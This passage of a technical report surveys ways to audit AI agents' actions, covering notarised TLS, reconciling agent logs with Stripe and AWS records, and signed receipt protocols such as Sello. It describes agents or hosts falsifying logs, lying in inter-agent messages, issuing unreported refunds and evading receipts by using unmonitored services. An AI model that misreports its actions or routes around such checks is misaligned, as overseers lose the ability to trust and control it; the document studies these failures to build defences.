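As a demonstration, Grigor and colleagues built VeriTrade, an agent that manages a cryptocurrency portfolio. It fetches prices and market sentiment through an enclave proxy, because that data is public. It then uses a notarised call, which keeps its prompt and API key secret, to ask Claude Haiku 4.5 what to trade. It places its orders on CoW Swap, a decentralised exchange, and publishes the proofs with each decision. Over 20 runs, a notarised decision took 5.8 seconds on average, against 4.2 with an enclave proxy. The difference hardly matters for an agent that trades only periodically.

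Anyone can check that a published decision came from the declared model and data, but not how many other decisions the host discarded. A host that wants VeriTrade to buy a certain coin can keep asking the model until it recommends the purchase, then publish only that run with a genuine proof. The host could also present an old decision as a new one, because VET does not yet prove when a result was produced. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge both problems and propose trusted timestamps or public random values to address the second. They claim that VET authenticates outputs, but not that it makes an agent independent of its host.

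### Proving a bill without showing the reply

Many agents reach models and tools through a router, a company such as OpenRouter that holds the API keys and charges for use. An ordinary router reads every request and reply, and the agent can't tell whether the router sent its request to a cheaper model. *TrustedARI* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of a shared client to routers. The agent and the router open a TLS 1.3 connection together, and both contribute to the request.

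1. They agree on a template that fixes the form of the request and says who fills in each field. The agent supplies the prompt, and the router supplies its API key.
2. During the handshake, the agent checks that it is connected to the right provider.
3. The parties assemble and encrypt the request jointly. Neither sees what the other has filled in. They pad each field to a fixed length, so that its true length stays secret too.
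4. The provider's encrypted reply reaches both parties, but the router then gives up its share of the key, so that only the agent can read it.

The router therefore can't see how much to charge, and the agent has an incentive to report too little, so TrustedARI makes the agent prove the usage it reports. Let *R* be the full reply contained in the provider's encrypted records, φ the position of the usage field, and *v* the figure the agent reports. The agent gives the router a zero-knowledge proof that *R*[φ] = *v*. If the provider recorded 1,200 units of text and the agent reports 200, the agent can't produce a valid proof. The router learns the usage figure and nothing else about the reply.

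Li and colleagues generated the proof 28 times as fast by covering only the small part of the reply that contains the billing fields. Building the request jointly added 0.19 seconds of computation, and providers did not have to change anything.

The security proof assumes that both parties follow the protocol, even if they choose their inputs selfishly and try to learn each other's secrets. An agent whose software an attacker has rewritten might not follow it, and Li and colleagues discuss stronger protection only as an extension. The proof the shop receives also covers only the fields the parties agreed on in advance. The shop could use it to check what a call cost, but not whether the agent had a good reason to make the call.

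### Two improvements from 2026

TLSNotary supports only TLS 1.2, but the method can also work with TLS 1.3. *Ticket to Hide* (Little, Roche and Varia, 2026) presents a protocol for TLS 1.3 that also hides which server the client contacted. The notary learns only that it was one of a known set of servers. This could keep a notary from learning which payment company the shop uses. With 100 servers, the whole exchange took less than three seconds over a long-distance network, about 3.5 times as long as an ordinary TLS 1.3 connection.

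Little and colleagues also describe their protocol as the first of its kind to work with post-quantum key exchange, which is designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. IPTF, an Ethereum privacy group, had called the lack of post-quantum support an unsolved problem in current designs for notarised TLS. Such support matters for records that must stay secret or convincing for many years.

Most MPC-TLS proofs also need special software to check them, which an insurer's claims department is unlikely to have. *ACTS* (Della Monica, Visconti and colleagues, 2026) turns the result into a standard RSA signature. In its test case, a user downloads a PDF from a server, and the notary signs it without seeing the document. Anyone can then check the signature in an ordinary PDF reader. The notary can also set a policy for the hidden data and refuse to sign if the data fails it. A shop could use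 something similar to give an insurer a signed statement from Stripe's website, although the insurer would still have to trust the notary.

### What a valid proof leaves open

Suppose the shop has a flawless proof that Stripe refunded $2,000 at noon on Monday. The proof shows that somebody with a valid key sent the request and that Stripe sent this reply. To learn whether the refund was allowed, the insurer has to compare the proof with the mandate. To check the daily limit, the insurer also needs evidence of every other refund that day.

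A proof can't show that the host reported every action. If the agent issues ten refunds and its host notarises three, all three proofs are valid, but the file has no record of the other seven. The host can issue those seven without the notary because Stripe accepts an ordinary connection with the same key. Finding unreported actions requires checking Stripe's own records.

A true reply can also go out of date. A pending card refund can still fail or be cancelled, so the customer may never have received the $2,000. The shop can notarise a new request for the refund's record on Friday, but that only shows the refund's state on Friday.

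The insurer must also trust that the notary did not help the shop cheat. Together, the client and the notary hold both shares of every session key, so they could forge any reply, just as an ordinary client could. Cryptography can't rule this out for someone who was not in the session. A notary run by the shop itself therefore gives an insurer little more assurance than the shop's log.

The insurer can remove this doubt by acting as the notary. It then knows that the notary did not collude, but it must be online for every refund, and its signature may not convince anyone else. TLSNotary also suggests requiring signatures from several independent notaries, so that a cheat would have to corrupt most or all of them. Each notary needs its own session, which is awkward for a request that moves money. The shop could issue the refund once and then have each notary witness a separate request to read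 the refund record. Some projects rely on notaries' incentives rather than their honesty, by requiring them to deposit money that they lose if they cheat.

Even with an honest notary, the proof usually comes too late to prevent the loss. Stripe confirms a refund only after making it, so proof of that confirmation can't prevent the refund. But a later step can be made to wait for the proof. Peer releases cryptocurrency only after a check confirms that the buyer's payment arrived. Similarly, the shop could block its agent from sending a replacement product until the shop has proof that an earlier refund failed. This is probably more effort than a $20 refund is worth. TessPay, a proposed payment system for agents, has a rule for deciding when a proof is worth producing.

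### Could the notary refuse to encrypt a forbidden request?

In MPC-TLS, the client can't encrypt its request without the notary, so if the notary stops cooperating, Stripe receives nothing it can accept. Existing notaries hardly use this power to block requests, but in principle a notary could enforce the mandate by checking the request against it before helping to encrypt the request.

No published MPC-TLS system appears to do this based on what a request contains. The design below is therefore an inference from how the protocols work, and nobody has shown that it would be secure or fast enough.

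The agent would have to be unable to connect to the service without the second party. In TLSNotary, the client supplies the API key, so if the second party refused, the agent could open an ordinary connection and send the $2,000 refund anyway. To prevent this, the second party would have to hold the API key, or the two would have to split it as they split the session keys.

The second party would also have to learn enough to apply the limits, and it could do so in different ways.

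| What the second party learns | What it could refuse | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Only the time and length of messages | A sixth session in one day | It can't tell $20 from $2,000 |
| The amount and the order, but not the rest | A refund above the limit for the order or the day | It sees some of the shop's business data |
| Only "allowed" or "forbidden", from a joint computation | The same refunds | The check adds to the work done while Stripe waits |

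In the last two cases, the check must apply to the exact bytes that the parties encrypt. Otherwise the agent could get one request approved and send another, as it can with a minted token. A fixed template would make the check easier, because the amount would always be in the same place. For the $1,000 daily limit, the second party would also have to keep a running total, as a broker does.

TrustedARI comes closest. The router holds the API key, so the agent can't go around it, and the request follows a template that both have approved. The router can therefore refuse a service or a type of request, but not a particular amount, because TrustedARI is designed to hide from it whatever the agent fills in. The template's fixed field lengths might allow a very rough limit. Stripe counts in cents, so a five-digit amount field could not exceed $999.99, which would stop the $2,000 refund but not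 one for $900.

ACTS supplies another part of the design, a notary that applies a policy to data it can't read. But the notary checks the data after it has arrived, and can only refuse to sign. To apply such a check to the outgoing request, the parties would have to run it before they finish encrypting the request.

An ordinary broker that holds the key and reads the request can already enforce the same limits and is much simpler. The joint design would be worth the added complexity mainly where the shop doesn't want to trust the enforcer with the whole key or the contents of requests. An insurer, for instance, could hold half of the API key and block refunds outside the mandate without reading customers' data. An intruder at the insurer could not issue refunds with only half the key.

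## Checking the agent's reports against the provider's own records

A notarised reply can prove that one refund happened, but not that the agent issued no others. To find refunds that the agent never reported, the shop has to start from Stripe's own list. This is ground-truthing, checking an agent's account of its actions against records fetched from the provider by a route the agent does not control. It works at legacy services because they already keep records for their customers' bookkeeping, but it can only detect a forbidden refund after the agent has issued it.

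### How the check works

Accountants call the comparison of two sets of records reconciliation. For the shop's refunds, a program called a reconciler could do it as follows.

1. The reconciler runs on a machine that the agent can't reach. It has its own Stripe key, which can read charges, refunds and balances but can't change anything.
2. It downloads every refund for the period directly from Stripe.
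3. It looks for an approval and an entry in the agent's log that match each refund, comparing the approval's identifier, the order and the amount.
4. It then works in the other direction and looks for approvals and log entries that have no refund at Stripe.
5. It sorts the differences by type and passes them to a person.

Suppose the owner approved three refunds on Monday, and the agent's log lists the same three.

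| Order | Approved | Agent's log | Stripe's records | Type of mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1041 | $80 | $80 | None | Approved but not executed |
| 1042 | None | None | $120 | Executed but not approved |
| 1043 | $150 | $150 | $1,500 | Executed with a different amount |
| 1044 | $60 | $60 | $60 and $60 | Executed twice |

The agent's log matches the approvals in every row, so comparing only those two would not reveal any errors. Both total $290, while Stripe refunded $1,740. Comparing the totals would reveal a problem but understate it, because the missing $80 refund offsets part of the $1,530 that should not have been refunded.

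Each mismatch can have an innocent cause. The refund on order 1041 may have failed or still be on its way, and the second refund on order 1044 may be a retry with a new idempotency key. The refund on order 1042 may not have come from the agent. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which an agent's signed log lists three emails and the company's mail gateway lists four. The signature is valid, but it covers only the entries in the log. The extra email may have gone out by a route that the agent does not log, its log entry may have disappeared, or somebody else may have sent it from the agent's account. The shop can avoid much of this doubt by giving the agent a key that nobody else uses.

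Zhao also shows that a claim about an agent is easier to refute than to support. The $1,500 refund alone refutes the claim that the agent refunded only what the owner approved. To support that claim, the shop needs both an approval for each refund and evidence covering every refund from a source the agent does not control. If the shop had lost Monday's approvals, it could not determine whether the refund on order 1042 was a violation.

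### Why a second record helps

The agent's log comes from its harness, the software that runs the model and calls its tools. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a second record can expose errors in such logs. They kept a ledger of the messages between harness and model where the harness couldn't control it, then checked the ledger and the harness's own record against each other.

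One set of tests used 66 records, each with a single entry removed, changed or added. The comparison with the ledger found 64 of the alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. Without the ledger, one language model noticed only 49% of the alterations in another set of 115 altered records, and a panel of people noticed 37%.

Hash-chaining the log did not help either. Dai and colleagues made a harness write false records in 28 runs, and the harness's hash chain passed its check every time. A hash chain shows that nobody has changed an entry since the harness wrote it, but not that the entry was true.

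Records can also be incomplete when nobody has tampered with them. In 19 of 28 runs, the records of SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, left out tool calls that the model had made. A mismatch is therefore a reason to investigate and not yet evidence of dishonesty.

Stripe's records contain less than this ledger. The shop can use them to catch a false refund amount, but not a false account of why the agent chose that amount. Where a provider keeps poor records, the shop can add its own. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a setup in which a proxy logs each tool call and a separate log records shell commands. Both logs are kept in a directory that the agent can read but not modify. After each session, a script compares the logs with the agent's account.

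### Which records the shop can use

| Record | What it covers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stripe balance transactions | Every movement into or out of the Stripe balance | They show that money moved, not whether the owner approved it |
| Stripe webhooks | Events in the account, soon after they happen | A notice can get lost, or an intruder on the receiving server can discard it |
| AWS CloudTrail | Calls to AWS and the credentials behind them | It does not show what the calls cost |
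| AWS cost reports | The cost of what the account used | They arrive late and can be wrong |
| Bank statements | Money entering and leaving the bank account | They give little detail |

Stripe's *Balance transaction types* recommends balance transactions as the starting point for reports on an account's balance. The reconciler also needs the refund records, because their metadata can hold the approval's identifier. Webhooks are useful for a quick warning, but the reconciler should still download the full list later in case one went missing.

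An insurer that doubts the shop's copy of these records can ask for its own read-only key and download them from Stripe. This is simpler than using a notary, but it shows the insurer more of the shop's customer data.

A bank statement is the least detailed of these records, since Stripe usually combines many payments and refunds into one payout. It is still useful because neither Stripe nor AWS writes it. If Stripe's list of transactions does not add up to the payouts that reached the bank, either the list or the shop's reading of it is wrong.

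### The signed digests in AWS CloudTrail

AWS can't check the signature on a mandate, but it can sign its own records. Its CloudTrail service logs activity in an account and delivers the log files to the customer's storage. AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* describes the signing as follows.

1. CloudTrail computes a SHA-256 hash of each log file it delivers.
2. Every hour, it creates a digest file that lists the log files from the last hour and their hashes. The digest also contains the signature of the previous digest, which links them in a chain.
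3. CloudTrail signs the digest with a private key. Each AWS region has its own key pair, and the customer checks the signature with the public key.

If somebody edits a log file, its hash no longer matches the one in the digest, and if somebody deletes the file, the digest still lists it. The customer can also show that CloudTrail delivered no log files during a certain period, which a collection of separate proofs can't do.

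This is stronger evidence than the HMACs on most AWS requests, which the customer could have forged. But unlike a receipt that a service signs for one action, a digest covers an hour of log files.

AWS provides a command that checks the newest digest in a chosen period and then works backwards. If a digest is missing or invalid, the command reports the period it could not check. The shop should read the whole result, not just the count of valid log files. In an AWS example, one of 23 digests fails, yet the summary reports that 63 of 63 log files are valid, because the count excludes the log files listed in the failed digest.

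The check has some practical limits:

- CloudTrail creates digests by default for new trails (its name for a logging setup) made in the AWS console, but the shop has to run the check itself.
- AWS's command works only on files in their original location. An insurer that receives copies needs another tool, which it can build from AWS's instructions.
- The digests go to the same storage bucket as the logs. An agent that could delete files there could destroy the evidence, although the gap would show. The agent should have no write access to the bucket and no permission to change the trail.

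A valid digest shows that nobody has altered the log since AWS delivered it. The log can show which credentials started 20 machines, but the shop still has to compare that action with the mandate.

### Whether an effect still holds

A genuine record can still mislead, because a later action may have undone the one it describes. Suppose the owner tells the agent to stop its 20 machines, and CloudTrail shows that it did so at noon. If the agent started them again at one o'clock, the noon record is still true, but the machines are costing $600 an hour. The reconciler has to read the later records too, or query AWS for which machines are running now.

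*PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) examines this problem in messages between agents. For example, an agent might claim that a person approved a refund when it asks another agent to issue it. Under PCM (Proof-Carrying Messages), the sender attaches records from a log that it can't write to. The receiver's software then classes each claim as proven, unproven or failed.

Only a record that the agent did not write can prove what the agent claims. The record may come from a separate program that carried out the call, or from an observer such as a network proxy that reports which servers the agent contacted. If the observer recorded only an attempt to connect, the claim that the agent reached the server remains unproven.

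Ghosh tested PCM on 926 messages, of which 712 were lies. It accepted 10 of the lies (1.4%), all of which relied on outdated evidence. In five, software tests had passed but failed after somebody changed the code. In the other five, the agent cited the first version of a file it had since overwritten. PCM also classed as unproven all 72 claims backed only by the agent's own report.

These results missed two targets that Ghosh had set in advance, which were to accept no lies and to prove at least 99% of well-supported honest claims. PCM proved 76 of the 78 such claims. In the other two cases, the agent had reached a web server that returned an error page, and PCM treated this as a failure. Ghosh's models of six existing protocols accepted between 504 and 712 of the lies. However, Ghosh chose the types of lie and built the models from the protocols' specifications, without running the actual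 software.

Ghosh suggests that the receiver guard against old evidence by rejecting records that are over a certain age or that predate the last known change. For a file, the receiver can compare the hash in the record with the hash of its own copy, which is the only one of these checks that completely rules out a later change. PCM can't prove that something did not happen, because the sender chooses which records to attach. A reconciler is less affected by this limit because it downloads the whole list itself.

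The tests also showed that a reconciler could accept an approval that was given for a different action. An early version of PCM accepted approval of a $5 refund as support for a $50 request. In an earlier draft, an agent could also name a call "refund-81-approved" when it only read a file, get a person to approve it, and then cite that approval as approval for a refund. The reconciler should therefore check that the order and amount in the approval match those in the request, and the approval's identifier should come from the broker, not the agent.

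### When nobody knows whether a request took effect

Suppose the agent requests a $150 refund, the reply gets lost, and the owner withdraws the agent's permission before anyone learns the outcome. The reconciler searches Stripe's records and finds no matching refund.

An empty search does not show that the refund failed. *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (2026) counts a failure as definite only if something certifies that the provider did not act. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, point out that a search can be accurate while an earlier request is still on its way. The provider may also have already acted, but the record has not yet appeared.

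In *Permission to Retry*, Marla and Bhatnagar (2026) compared four ways of recovering from such interruptions. They simulated 42 sequences of events around a refund, including lost replies, withdrawn permissions and requests that took effect late. They ran each method on two systems for resuming interrupted work, and each gave the same results on both.

| What the software does after an interruption | Sequences handled correctly | What went wrong in the others |
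|---|---|---|
| Sends the request again with a new idempotency key | 30 of 42 | Duplicate refunds |
| Checks that the permission still holds, then sends again with a new key | 36 of 42 | Duplicate refunds |
| Sends again with the original key | 31 of 42 | Duplicates where the provider did not recognise the key, and retries after the permission had ended |
| Looks up the earlier request and never sends it again | 42 of 42 | Nothing |

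The last method completed 21 refunds, correctly refused 15 and left six unresolved. Its score was perfect partly because "unknown" counted as correct when the evidence was inconclusive. Marla and Bhatnagar also wrote the recovery methods, the simulated provider and the scoring program. Still, the result applies well to a reconciler, because looking up an old refund requires only read access, which the shop can leave in place after it withdraws the agent's permission to issue new refunds.

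While a refund is unresolved, the shop has to decide whether to count it towards the daily limit. Zhou and Zhang explain that if the shop releases the reserved amount, the agent may spend it twice, but holding it indefinitely could block useful work. Suppose the agent has refunded $700 and the outcome of the $150 request is unknown. If the shop ignores the $150, it could approve another $200 and end the day at $1,050, above its $1,000 limit. The shop should count the $150 until it has evidence that the refund failed and can no longer take effect.

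The shop also has to decide whether a refund needs permission when the provider accepts the request or when the money moves. As Zhu and colleagues explain, if permission is required at acceptance, withdrawing it later does not make an accepted request unauthorised. If it is required when the money moves, the provider itself must either check again at that moment or be able to cancel the request. The reconciler needs this rule to label a refund that Stripe accepted just before permission was withdrawn.

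Withdrawing permission may not stop new requests either. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested a system with eight gateways that controlled an agent's access to files and a database. Each of two receivers was meant to pass news of a withdrawal to four gateways. Both acknowledged and stored the message, but the researchers cut one receiver's connection to its gateways.

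Those four gateways received 112 of the 225 calls. They allowed all 112, and all 112 took effect. Liu and colleagues confirmed this from records of the files and the database, not from the gateways' replies. The result was the same in all 30 rounds on each of two separately built systems. The 112 calls are 49.78% of the total, but that share depends on how the researchers divided the calls between the gateways, so it does not estimate how often withdrawals fail in practice.

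Another test used a live agent that could choose its next step after each result. When the withdrawal reached the gateways, they denied all 31 of the agent's later calls. When it did not, the agent made 344 more calls and changed the files or the database 145 times.

Liu and colleagues therefore call a withdrawal complete only if every gateway has confirmed it and independent records show that no forbidden action took effect during a fixed period. If the gateways have confirmed but those records are missing, the verdict is "indeterminate". If a forbidden action took effect, it remains a violation even if a gateway confirms the withdrawal late.

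A shop that runs several copies of its broker could face the same problem, because one copy may keep using a mandate after the owner withdraws it. After withdrawing a mandate, the owner should get confirmation from every copy and then check Stripe for refunds issued since the withdrawal. If the shop also revokes the broker's Stripe key, an out-of-date copy can't issue new refunds with it.

### Checking only a sample

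A program can compare every refund with the approvals, so the shop has no reason to sample at that stage. Sampling is useful for checks that take a person's time, such as reading a customer's messages to decide whether a refund was justified.

Suppose the reviewer checks each refund with probability *q*, independently of the others. A bad refund escapes review with probability 1 − *q*, so all *m* bad refunds escape with probability

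(1 − *q*)ᵐ.

If the agent issues 200 refunds in a month and 10 of them are bad, a reviewer who checks 10% of the refunds will find one bad refund on average and has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of missing all 10. To reduce that chance to 5%, the reviewer would have to check about 26% of refunds, or 52 a month.

Sampling works poorly for rare, expensive mistakes. A 10% check misses a single bad refund nine times out of ten, so the shop should review every large refund and sample only the small ones.

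The formula assumes that the reviewer will recognise any bad refund they check and that the agent can't predict which refunds the reviewer will check. The sample must also come from Stripe's list, because a refund the agent never reported won't be in the agent's log.

### What the check can miss

The agent can do harm before the next check, and checking more often does not always reduce the loss. If Stripe's rules allow the agent 20 refunds of $200 a day, it can refund all $4,000 within minutes, so an hourly check may be no better than a nightly one. Frequent checks help more with rented machines, because their cost grows with time. An hourly check that lists the machines running at AWS, without waiting for the delayed billing data, could find the agent's 20 machines before they cost more than about $600.

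The reconciler also misses anything in an account that nobody watches. If the agent opens an account at another cloud company, the machines it rents there will not appear in the shop's AWS records. A bank or card statement may reveal the payment, but not if the agent uses a free trial or somebody else's key. Zhao lists this as a limit of any such audit, since records can't rule out an action that bypassed every recorded path.

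Finally, the provider's records may be wrong. The pricing error that produced AWS cost estimates of up to $2.5 trillion would have made an honest agent appear to have spent far more than it did. A signature would not have helped, because signing a wrong figure does not correct it. The shop should check surprising figures against another source, such as the list of running machines or the bank statement, before it blames the agent.

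## Records signed by both sides, and the Sello receipt protocol

Reconciliation compares two records, each written by one party. If the agent's log shows a $150 refund and the provider's shows $1,500, the shop knows one is wrong but can't prove to anyone else which amount the agent requested. A bilateral log can settle this because both parties sign the same request and reply, and each keeps the other's signature, so neither can alter the record or deny the exchange on its own.

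Two separate logs may not show which entries belong together, even when both are accurate. *From Conversations to Commitments* (Eberhardt and Habiba, 2026) describes an airline's agent that books hotel rooms for stranded passengers. Suppose somebody at the airline checks a hotel's offer, the hotel then revises it, and the agent accepts the revised offer. The logs may record both the check and the acceptance without showing that they concern different offers. In the paper's design, each reply therefore includes a hash of the exact message it answers, and the signature covers that hash.

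### One exchange with two signatures

Signet, an open-source tool for signing agents' requests, can produce a simple record signed by both sides. Suppose the shop's agent tries to refund $150 through a payment service that, unlike Stripe, supports Signet.

1. The agent's software writes the details *p* (the order and the amount) in a standard form and computes the hash *h* = SHA-256(*p*).
2. It builds a record *a* from the name of the action, *h*, the intended server, the time and a random number. It signs this with the agent's private key, which gives σ₁ = Sign(*k*₁, *a*).
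3. The server checks that the signature is valid, that it trusts the key, that the request is recent and meant for this server, and that the action and details match the signed record.
4. The server issues the refund and computes a hash *g* of its reply.
5. It adds *g* and the time to the agent's signed record and signs the result with its own key, which gives σ₂ = Sign(*k*₂, (*a*, σ₁, *g*, time)).
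6. Both sides keep the complete record.

In *Is that MCP request actually from your AI agent*, willamhou, who wrote Signet, says the server's checks take about 50 microseconds. In willamhou's example, an agent places an order at a price of 100, but the server receives a price of 10,000. The altered details no longer match *h*, so the server can reject the order. If the server processed the order anyway, it would have no agent's signature on the higher price. According to Prismer-AI, which publishes Signet, the server can also sign the outcome, such as "executed", "failed" or "rejected".

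A signature shows what a party committed to, but the signed statement may still be false. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a participant's signed record does not prove that an action happened. On the agent's side, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes proving that a key's holder signed something from proving that a human intended the result, and calls the latter an open problem.

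Requiring two signatures also helps when somebody steals one key. Liu and Yu (2026), in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, studied records of one company's agent delegating work to another's. A thief with the receiving company's key can forge a delegation if only that company signs, but not if both companies must sign. A thief with both keys can defeat every design Liu and Yu compared. In a live test of the two-signature check, all 30 genuine tasks passed and a forged one failed. The evidence added about 5% to the average running time.

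For the shop, this means an intruder with only the agent's key can't fake a record of a refund the service never made. But the intruder can still request a real $2,000 refund, and an honest service will issue it and sign the record.

### When one side stops after receiving the other's signature

In the exchange above, the agent signs first. Once the service has σ₁, it can issue the refund and never send σ₂. It can then prove what the shop requested, but the shop can't prove what the service did. If the service signed first, the agent could withhold its signature in the same way. A final message confirming that the agent received σ₂ doesn't help either, because the agent could withhold that message.

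No ordering of messages solves this problem. In *Fair Exchange*, Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner credit the proof to Even and Yacobi in 1980, and Pagnia and Gärtner wrote a technical report on the result in 1999. An exchange is fair in the strong sense if it never ends with only one party holding the other's signature. The proof assumes that two parties who distrust each other, A and B, can guarantee a fair exchange without help, and derives a contradiction.

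1. The protocol must end, so there is a round *n* in which A first has enough information to obtain B's signature.
2. B doesn't trust A, so B takes part in round *n* only if it could already obtain A's signature after some earlier round *m*.
3. After round *m*, B can therefore stop. B has A's signature and A does not have B's, so the protocol was not fair.

Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved that fair exchange requires a party that everyone trusts even in a synchronous system, where messages arrive within a known time, so deadlines do not remove that requirement.

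The simplest solution is for both sides to send their signatures to a trusted third party, which checks them and passes them on. Asokan, Shoup and Waidner designed a protocol that needs the third party only if someone cheats or crashes. Pagnia and colleagues describe one way to do this, in which a party first sends its signature encrypted, with a proof that the third party could decrypt it. If that party later refuses to send the signature itself, the third party can supply it.

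This works better for contracts than for receipts. The text of a contract exists before anyone signs it, but an honest service can't sign "refund completed" until it has completed the refund. It could deposit a signature on "request accepted" in advance, but that wouldn't prove that the refund was completed.

The shop can instead limit the damage by making its agent wait for each receipt before sending the next request. A service that stops signing then leaves only one action without a receipt. But a lost reply looks the same as a refusal to sign, so the agent would have to wait while the shop looked up the refund in the provider's records.

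### How Sello works

Sello is a protocol in which only the service signs. Figuera designed it in *Notarized Agents* (2026) for owners who don't trust the company that runs their agent. Figuera compares it to Apple's Find My network, in which passing iPhones report the location of a lost tag in a form that only the tag's owner can decrypt.

Suppose a hosting company runs the shop's agent, and the agent requests a refund from a payment service that supports Sello.

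1. The agent presents an authorisation token that contains the shop's public encryption key. The token issuer's signature covers this key, so the host can't substitute another one.
2. The service checks the issuer's signature and reads the key. It then issues the refund or refuses it.
3. The service writes down the type of action, a hash of the request, a hash of the reply, the result ("success", "error" or "denied") and the time.
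4. It encrypts these details so that only the shop can read them, then signs the encrypted version: receipt = Sign(*k*_service, Encrypt(*K*_shop, details)).
5. It sends the receipt to a public log, labelled with a hash of the token. The log returns a proof that it has included the receipt.
6. Later, the shop hashes its own copy of the token and searches the log for receipts with that label. It checks the log's proof and the service's signature on each one, then decrypts it.

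The standard fields do not include the refund amount. If the host reports a $200 refund but the service received a request for $2,000, the hash in the receipt won't match the host's version. The shop then knows that the report is false, but it doesn't know the true amount unless the service included it in an extra field. If the shop knows everything else in the request, it can find the amount by trying each possibility, since a $2,400 order allows only 240,000 amounts in whole cents.

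The public log is a transparency log, to which services can add entries but whose existing entries nobody can change unnoticed. It arranges hashes of the entries in a Merkle tree. With four receipts, the log computes

*h*₁₂ = H(*h*₁, *h*₂), *h*₃₄ = H(*h*₃, *h*₄), root = H(*h*₁₂, *h*₃₄),

where *h*₁ to *h*₄ are the hashes of the receipts. To prove that it includes the third receipt, the log supplies *h*₄ and *h*₁₂, from which anyone with the receipt can recompute the root. A proof for one receipt in a million needs only about 20 hashes. Independent witnesses also sign the root, so the log's operator can't quietly rewrite the tree.

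Figuera identifies four properties that make receipts useful to the owner:

| Property | What it achieves |
|---|---|
| The service that receives the request signs the receipt | The agent and its host can't forge it |
| The service encrypts the receipt to the key in the token | The contents stay secret in a public log |
| The service publishes the receipt in a log with witnesses | Nobody can alter an entry unnoticed |
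| The owner finds receipts by the token's hash | The owner doesn't need the host's help |

According to Figuera, none of seven similar systems has all four properties. Figuera marks Signet as lacking the first, which seems unfair because the same paper describes how Signet's server signs replies with its own key.

### Sello's threat model and speed

Figuera assumes that an attacker may control the agent, its host and the network between the host and the service. The attacker may also rewrite every local log, read the public log and submit false entries to it. Sello is meant to withstand all this as long as the attacker has neither the services' signing keys nor the owner's decryption key, and at least one service the agent uses is honest.

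A thief who steals a service's key can forge receipts until the service revokes the key. Sello decides which receipts to reject by when the log added them, because the thief can write any date inside a receipt. Suppose the thief steals the key on Monday and the service revokes it on Wednesday. A forged receipt dated the previous Friday fails if it reaches the log on Thursday, but still passes if it reached the log on Tuesday.

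In Figuera's tests on an Apple M2 laptop, a service took a median of 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt, and an owner took 0.28 milliseconds to check one. Each receipt was 467 bytes, whatever the size of the request. At these speeds, a service that handles 1,000 requests a second and issues a receipt for each would use a little under half of one processor core to create them, and an owner could check 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds.

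The tests used a simulated log on the same machine, so they don't measure the time needed to reach a real one. Figuera suggests that services reply to the agent immediately and submit the receipt afterwards. This keeps refunds fast, but if the service crashes between the two steps, a refund could go through without a receipt.

### Missing and false receipts

Figuera concedes that Sello can't detect suppression, in which the agent avoids services that issue receipts. The owner can't distinguish an agent that acts elsewhere from one that does nothing. As a partial remedy, Figuera suggests that chosen services send signed messages at regular intervals, whether or not the agent contacts them. If messages were missing, the owner would have reason to suspect interference, but the messages would not show what the agent did at other services.

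The log can also withhold receipts. If it has 20 receipts for a token and returns only 10, those 10 will still pass every check. An owner who needs the full set can download the whole log or ask services to publish their receipts in several independent logs. Rekor, the log Sello currently uses, may not support searches by the token's hash without additional software.

Sello also cannot detect a service that colludes with the host and signs false receipts. Figuera suggests comparing the receipts of all the services involved in an action, since a false receipt would have no matching receipt from the other services. For a refund, however, the payment service may be the only one involved, leaving no other receipts to compare.

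The greatest obstacle is that no service issues Sello receipts. Figuera admits that services have no reason to, and describes three things that could change this:

- Regulators could require receipts. The EU's AI Act already requires automatic logging for high-risk systems, although it doesn't prescribe Sello's format.
- Payment protocols for agents could pay only those services that issue receipts.
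- Customers could pay more to services that issue them.

None of these seems likely to persuade a company like Stripe to sign receipts soon. A shop's refund agent may not count as high-risk, and most shops already accept Stripe's records without a signature. A service also takes on some risk by signing, because a customer could use the receipt against it in a dispute.

### TLS-N, an earlier proposal for web servers to sign

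Well before the current interest in agents, researchers proposed that web servers sign their replies. Ritzdorf, Wüst and colleagues (2018), in *TLS-N*, extended TLS so that a server could sign a whole session. The client asks for this when it connects. The server then keeps a running hash of everything the two sides send, along with the order of the messages and the session's start time. When the client requests evidence, the server signs this summary with the private key it already uses for TLS. The client can hide passwords and other secrets before showing the proof to anyone.

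The server signs requests as well as replies, because a reply may mean little without the request it answers. Suppose the shop asks about a $20 refund and then about a $2,000 refund, and the service answers "completed" to the first and "failed" to the second. If the signed record began after the first request, the shop could present "completed" as the answer about the $2,000 refund. TLS-N prevents this by starting the record when the connection opens.

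For replies of up to 10 KB, TLS-N added less than 1.5 milliseconds per request. It also needs no new list of trusted keys, whereas Sello relies on a registry that Figuera calls a stopgap. But TLS-N gives the evidence to the client, so a dishonest host can throw it away or never ask for it. A Sello service sends the receipt to the log without going through the host.

*ROSEN* (2021) criticises earlier proposals to sign TLS sessions for not being robust enough where reliability matters and for making the server sign everything in a session. TLS-N also has Sello's main difficulty, which is that the server has to install it.

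### Who can sign when the service will not

At a legacy service, the shop has to get its receipts from someone else, and their value depends on who holds the signing key.

The easiest choice is the agent's runtime, the software that carries out the model's requests. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the runtime protects each receipt with an HMAC, using a key that the model can't access. If the model's output reports a refund that the model never requested, there will be no receipt for it. However, anyone who controls the host can forge receipts, and an HMAC would not convince outsiders even if the host were secure. Kodathala acknowledges the same weakness in aiAuthZ's records. Public-key signatures would remove it, but they would add some delay and make keys harder to manage.

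A gateway on a separate machine offers better protection against an intruder on the agent's host. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) proposes a standard format for such a gateway's receipts. It is an individual Internet-Draft from August 2026 and has no standing as a standard. A gateway such as protect-mcp, made by Farley's company ScopeBlind, sits between the agent and its MCP server.

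1. It compares the agent's request with a policy and decides whether to allow it, deny it, limit the rate or ask a human.
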